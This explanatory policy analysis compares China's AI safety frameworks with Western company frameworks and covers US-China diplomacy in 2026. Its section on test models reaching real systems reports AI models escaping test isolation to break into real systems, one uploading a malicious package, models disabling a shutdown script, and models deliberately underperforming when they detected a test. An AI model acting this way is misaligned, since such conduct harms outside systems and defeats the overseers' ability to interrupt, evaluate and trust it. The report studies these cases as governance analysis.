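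OpenAI has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published outside evidence for the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. Both models broke into it unaided in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

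The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating. The test measured the models' capabilities but could not show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the models for such an attack.

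Both models are publicly available, so OpenAI presumably decided that its safeguards met the standard. The threshold still created a definite point at which the company had to stop and justify itself, and a claim about the models' abilities that a government institute could check. TC260's warning about attacks by unskilled people concerns the same danger but sets no such point.

### When test models reached real systems

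In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July was the first to attract wide attention. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google also confirmed cases. In a related case in August, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

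TC260 responded quickly. The first box in version 3.0, on "unexpected autonomous behavior", refers to models that exploited weaknesses or configuration errors in a test environment, broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their scores. It also mentions models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested. TC260 attributes all this to industry reports and names no company or country.

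Anthropic's account of its own cases, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), is narrower and more detailed. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

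Although the setup was faulty, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

TC260 describes agents that form an intention to attack by themselves. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, people had given the models an attacking task, and the models carried it out in the wrong place and paid too little attention to warning signs. OpenAI's models, which left their test environment, fit TC260's description better. The difference affects the remedy, because better isolation and clearer limits on targets would help with a reckless model but would be less reliable against one that set out to evade them.

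The next steps are also clearer for a single company. Anthropic's diagnosis points to checking that a test network is closed and training models to stop when the evidence suggests that a target is real. TC260's box ends with the broader problem that such behavior makes AI harder to control, interrupt and evaluate. Its principles call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

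In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, said the testing would combine self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center acknowledged that regular expert testing of safety guardrails, among other things, was still missing.

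Three layers of checking are better than one, but a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass all three, a weakness TC260 identifies. Evaluators would also need evidence from ordinary use, such as logs of agents' actions.

Disclosure is another gap. Anthropic investigated its own models and chose to publish the result. California's law might not have required it to report the four intrusions. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers, and the intrusions would probably fall outside it because they involved no injuries or concealment. Version 3.0 could not have required a report either.

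### The closest Chinese counterparts

China also has a document structured like the AI companies' frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is getting close to one.

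A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and can go into routine use with continued monitoring. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If a model is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. These rules are more demanding than anything in TC260's risk grading, where a high grade has no fixed consequence. Their structure resembles that of OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels.

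The laboratory has applied the framework to models from several companies. Its first analysis, in July 2025, found that none had crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the work in February 2026 with new tests on cyber offense, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Those results predate the models that broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, so they offer little reassurance about the current generation.

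Shanghai AI Laboratory has most clearly adopted the framework. Neither it nor Concordia AI can require a commercial developer to stop at a red line, and laboratories usually test other companies' models after release. The framework's influence on companies therefore depends on whether they choose to use it or a regulator tells them to.

The companies themselves have made looser promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI), signed its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behavior before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and support research on frontier risks. Western companies promise much of this too. The AIIA commitments don't set a level of danger at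 which a signatory must hold back a model, so an outsider would struggle to show that anyone had broken them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has a central role in the alliance. In a late 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly general AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But in February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such tests could provide the measurements the commitments need, but a poor score has no automatic consequence.

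The alliance has been more concrete about agents. Its guide to OpenClaw and similar systems (AIIA, 2026) sets out three principles: trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks. It also includes a checklist for deploying, using and retiring an agent. CAICT and Tencent's cloud business were among the main authors. The guide is useful to a company installing somebody else's agent, but it does not help much with deciding whether the underlying model was safe to release.

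Some Chinese developers have taken safety measures without a public threshold. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, and Kimi's use for cyber offense was curbed the following month. From its own monitoring, Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

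## How far analysts think the frameworks overlap

By September 2026, TC260 was warning about most of the severe risks covered by the EU Code and the company frameworks. Some analysts think Chinese and Western experts have come to fear the same things. Others think the two sides have different priorities despite using similar language, or that Beijing uses such documents to gain influence abroad. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, since a government could fear an accident and also want diplomatic credit for its caution.

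### A measurement from 2024

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the overlap in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024, before version 1.0 existed, they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked each passage about a risk or a method of governance, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences between their judgments by discussion.

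The analysts called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of stakeholders |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; poor explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
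| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

China and the United States agreed more about risks than about what to do about them, and they agreed most on everyday matters such as reliability. Among dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on CBRN weapons. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that replicates itself or evades human control, risks that American documents discussed far more.

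Even on weapons, the Chinese and American approaches differed. CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI adds to what a weapons maker could already find on the internet. A model could refuse every question on a list of banned topics and still give a persistent user real help with a weapon, so a good result on CAICT's test would not show how much help the model adds.

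The study has weaknesses. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents but three of the American ones, and the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations. Many of those came from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also did not measure how consistently different people coded the same passage.

The study is still a useful baseline. Loss of control was one of the areas with the least overlap in early 2024, and TC260 has since added more on it than on any other area. Repeating the study with version 3.0 would probably show more agreement on that risk, though not necessarily on the remedies.

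### The case for convergence

Sheehan and Singer saw version 2.0 as a sign that Chinese policy experts were thinking more about catastrophic risks. They likened it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because both are guidance that may feed into later standards and rules. They thought version 2.0's passage on weapons was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". They also pointed to the long list of contributors, which included leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei, so the document's concerns were unlikely to be those of one office.

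Chinese experts read the document in much the same way. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations, giving as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary published by the CAC on its website explained the principle of preventing loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival. Officials can look to such commentaries for how to understand the text, though they are not policy.

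In autumn 2026, the China specialist Samm Sacks wrote that a reader could easily mistake a September report on frontier risks, linked to the CAC, for an American or European memo. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article, Sacks (2026) says the risks in the report range from attacks on power and health systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. The report also calls for evaluations before deployment.

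Sacks added that some Chinese rules are stricter than Western ones. A new regulation on companion chatbots, which aims to prevent self-harm, worried companies so much that some removed their products from app stores. In September, China's Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. These obligations address harms to individual users rather than the catastrophic risks that the company frameworks were written to address.

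Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies and eventually agreements with China. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objected that this plan brings China in last, although China has been regulating algorithms since 2022. In Carr's view, China's compulsory filings and security assessments already perform some of the functions of Amodei's evaluators.

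The Chinese procedure resembles Western ones, but its purpose is much less similar. Even Sacks, who is sympathetic to the Chinese effort, wrote that official reviews mainly check compliance with content rules.

Carr also cited the Carnegie analysis as describing China's attempt "to advance frontier safety" without heavy-handed regulation. But Sheehan and Singer were writing about version 2.0, not 3.0. They said the attempt's success depended on a highly effective evaluation system, which China had yet to build, and judged that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. Their article therefore supports Carr on China's intentions more than on its results.

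### Which risks come first

Sheehan and Singer thought political content would remain the government's priority. Concern about it had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs had been secondary concerns.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organization, argues that the American debate is about safety and speed, while the Chinese debate is about control and speed. In Lee's account, Americans argue about what a model might do and how much evidence its developer should need before releasing it. The Chinese government wants AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but without weakening the Communist Party's control over information and social order.

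Lee loosely matched these aims to parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry push for speed. A smaller community works on frontier risks and seems to have much less authority than either group. TC260 works under the CAC, which may explain why a single document covers both ideological security and AI that copies itself.

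Two texts from mid-September 2026 illustrate the difference in rank between political security and human survival. In the essay that warned about American models, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security and the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay did not mention human extinction. A day after the essay, TC260 released version 3.0, which includes human survival among the interests to protect. If the two concerns competed for money or staff, the minister's list would be a better guide to the outcome than the standards committee's.

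Companies have similar incentives. SCSP notes that a Chinese developer can lose business over politically sensitive output, which makes it hard to prioritize a possible catastrophe years away. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Part of China's apparent lag in evaluation may therefore be due to secrecy, since outsiders cannot distinguish unpublished tests from a lack of testing.

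The word *anquan* makes the priorities harder to interpret. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. A promise of more *anquan* could mean protection against rogue models, hackers or dissent, so how often the word appears doesn't show how far the two sides agree. TC260's description of a model that disables a shutdown script means the same thing in either language. President Xi's phrase "human control" is more ambiguous, and Lee asked whose control he meant.

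The human control that China's framework seeks to preserve may mean control by the Party, but the fear of losing it is no less genuine. Sheehan and Singer observed that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A government so concerned with order has its own reasons to want a reliable way to shut AI systems down, even if it would also use that power for censorship.

Some in China may feel confident that they could already stop a rogue AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagined Beijing responding to one by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. These measures would not stop copies of the model on computers abroad, and TC260's warnings about models that resist shutdown suggest that its experts do not share this confidence.

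### What Chinese developers expect from AI

Analysts also disagree about how seriously people in China take the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts in every field. This affects how much weight a warning about loss of control is likely to carry. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan said that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders see AI as a tool for many industries and have not started from the assumption that AGI is coming.

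Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies were more focused on AGI than most people believe. He thought they saw themselves as fast followers that could leave the hard work on alignment and security to American laboratories and then build on the results. This strategy would help explain why few of them have published their own thresholds. It is also risky, because American companies have not solved alignment or security either.

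Jacques Thibodeau offered a related explanation in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the sequel to a post arguing that the Western AI safety playbook does not transfer to China. His impression was that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet machines far beyond human ability. If so, they might accept TC260's advice on agents and still regard the risks to human survival it warns about as remote.

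Chinese audiences have been exposed to Western arguments about AI safety, so a lack of exposure does not explain why the frameworks differ. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were generally credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, but they often avoided subjects such as Party control and competition with the United States. Some of the vocabulary the frameworks share may have reached China this way, without the accompanying political arguments.

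### Domestic guidance or diplomacy

The intended audience matters because a text written to impress foreigners would be a poor guide to what Chinese developers will have to do. Sheehan and Singer found some evidence of a foreign audience. TC260 issued official English translations, and in version 2.0 it described the first version as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

On balance, though, they thought the document was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The first version had already led to domestic standards. TC260 also released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. China used the UN meetings to present a different, vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy.

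Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) takes the opposite view of version 3.0, because the framework's English text was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". But the earlier versions also had English texts, so the translation is not evidence of a new purpose. The long appendix on managing agents also seems unlikely to have been written for diplomats.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treated China's rules as part of a contest over international standards. It argued that if other countries adopt Chinese-style rules, Chinese companies can export their models more easily, while American companies face higher costs and awkward political choices. Cheap open-weight models help spread the standards. Wong and Fedasiuk granted that China's engagement might be more performance than substance, but thought it would win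 influence in developing countries anyway. They wanted the US government to help write the rules.

Their argument fits China's proposals at the United Nations better than it fits TC260's technical advice. It also doesn't settle whether that advice is good, because limits on an agent's permissions are useful whatever the committee's motive. The first Trump administration likewise used NIST to compete with China in international standards bodies, as Siddiqui and colleagues noted, but this does not mean NIST was insincere in listing risks.

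In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China acts on climate change because its policymakers came to believe in the danger themselves, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. His argument is a reason to hope that the domestic reading is right.

### The events of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would require China's cooperation. China's Foreign Ministry responded sharply on 14 September, dismissing the warnings as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim (2026) wrote in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wanted an equal say in setting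 standards.

TC260 released version 3.0 on the day of the rebuke. The release and the rebuke are compatible, because TC260 had put innovation first and a government can refuse to slow AI down while still wanting tests and emergency plans. President Trump also opposed the slowdown. The episode is weak evidence that China's safety language is empty, but it is some evidence that similar lists of risks will not lead to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

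Xi and Trump reached a more modest agreement in Washington later that month. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November. Thorbecke (2026) had reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that official talks were due to resume after a two-year halt. She also described a warning from an account linked to China's state broadcaster that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country.

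Shared concerns may have made the agreement easier to reach, but the channel does not depend on similar frameworks. Thorbecke pointed out in her October column that the channel would operate only after something had gone wrong, and that China had declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon affair. A government also cannot share information about an incident it does not know about.

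In November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning in an essay arguing that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", although China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

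The essay is evidence against the claim that only a few technical experts in China worry about losing control of AI. But it may reflect only the journal's view, and it neither calls for slowing down nor gives developers new duties. Officials who want stricter standards can now cite the Party's journal, but a mandatory test of whether models can self-replicate or help with weapons would be much better evidence of a change in policy than another warning.
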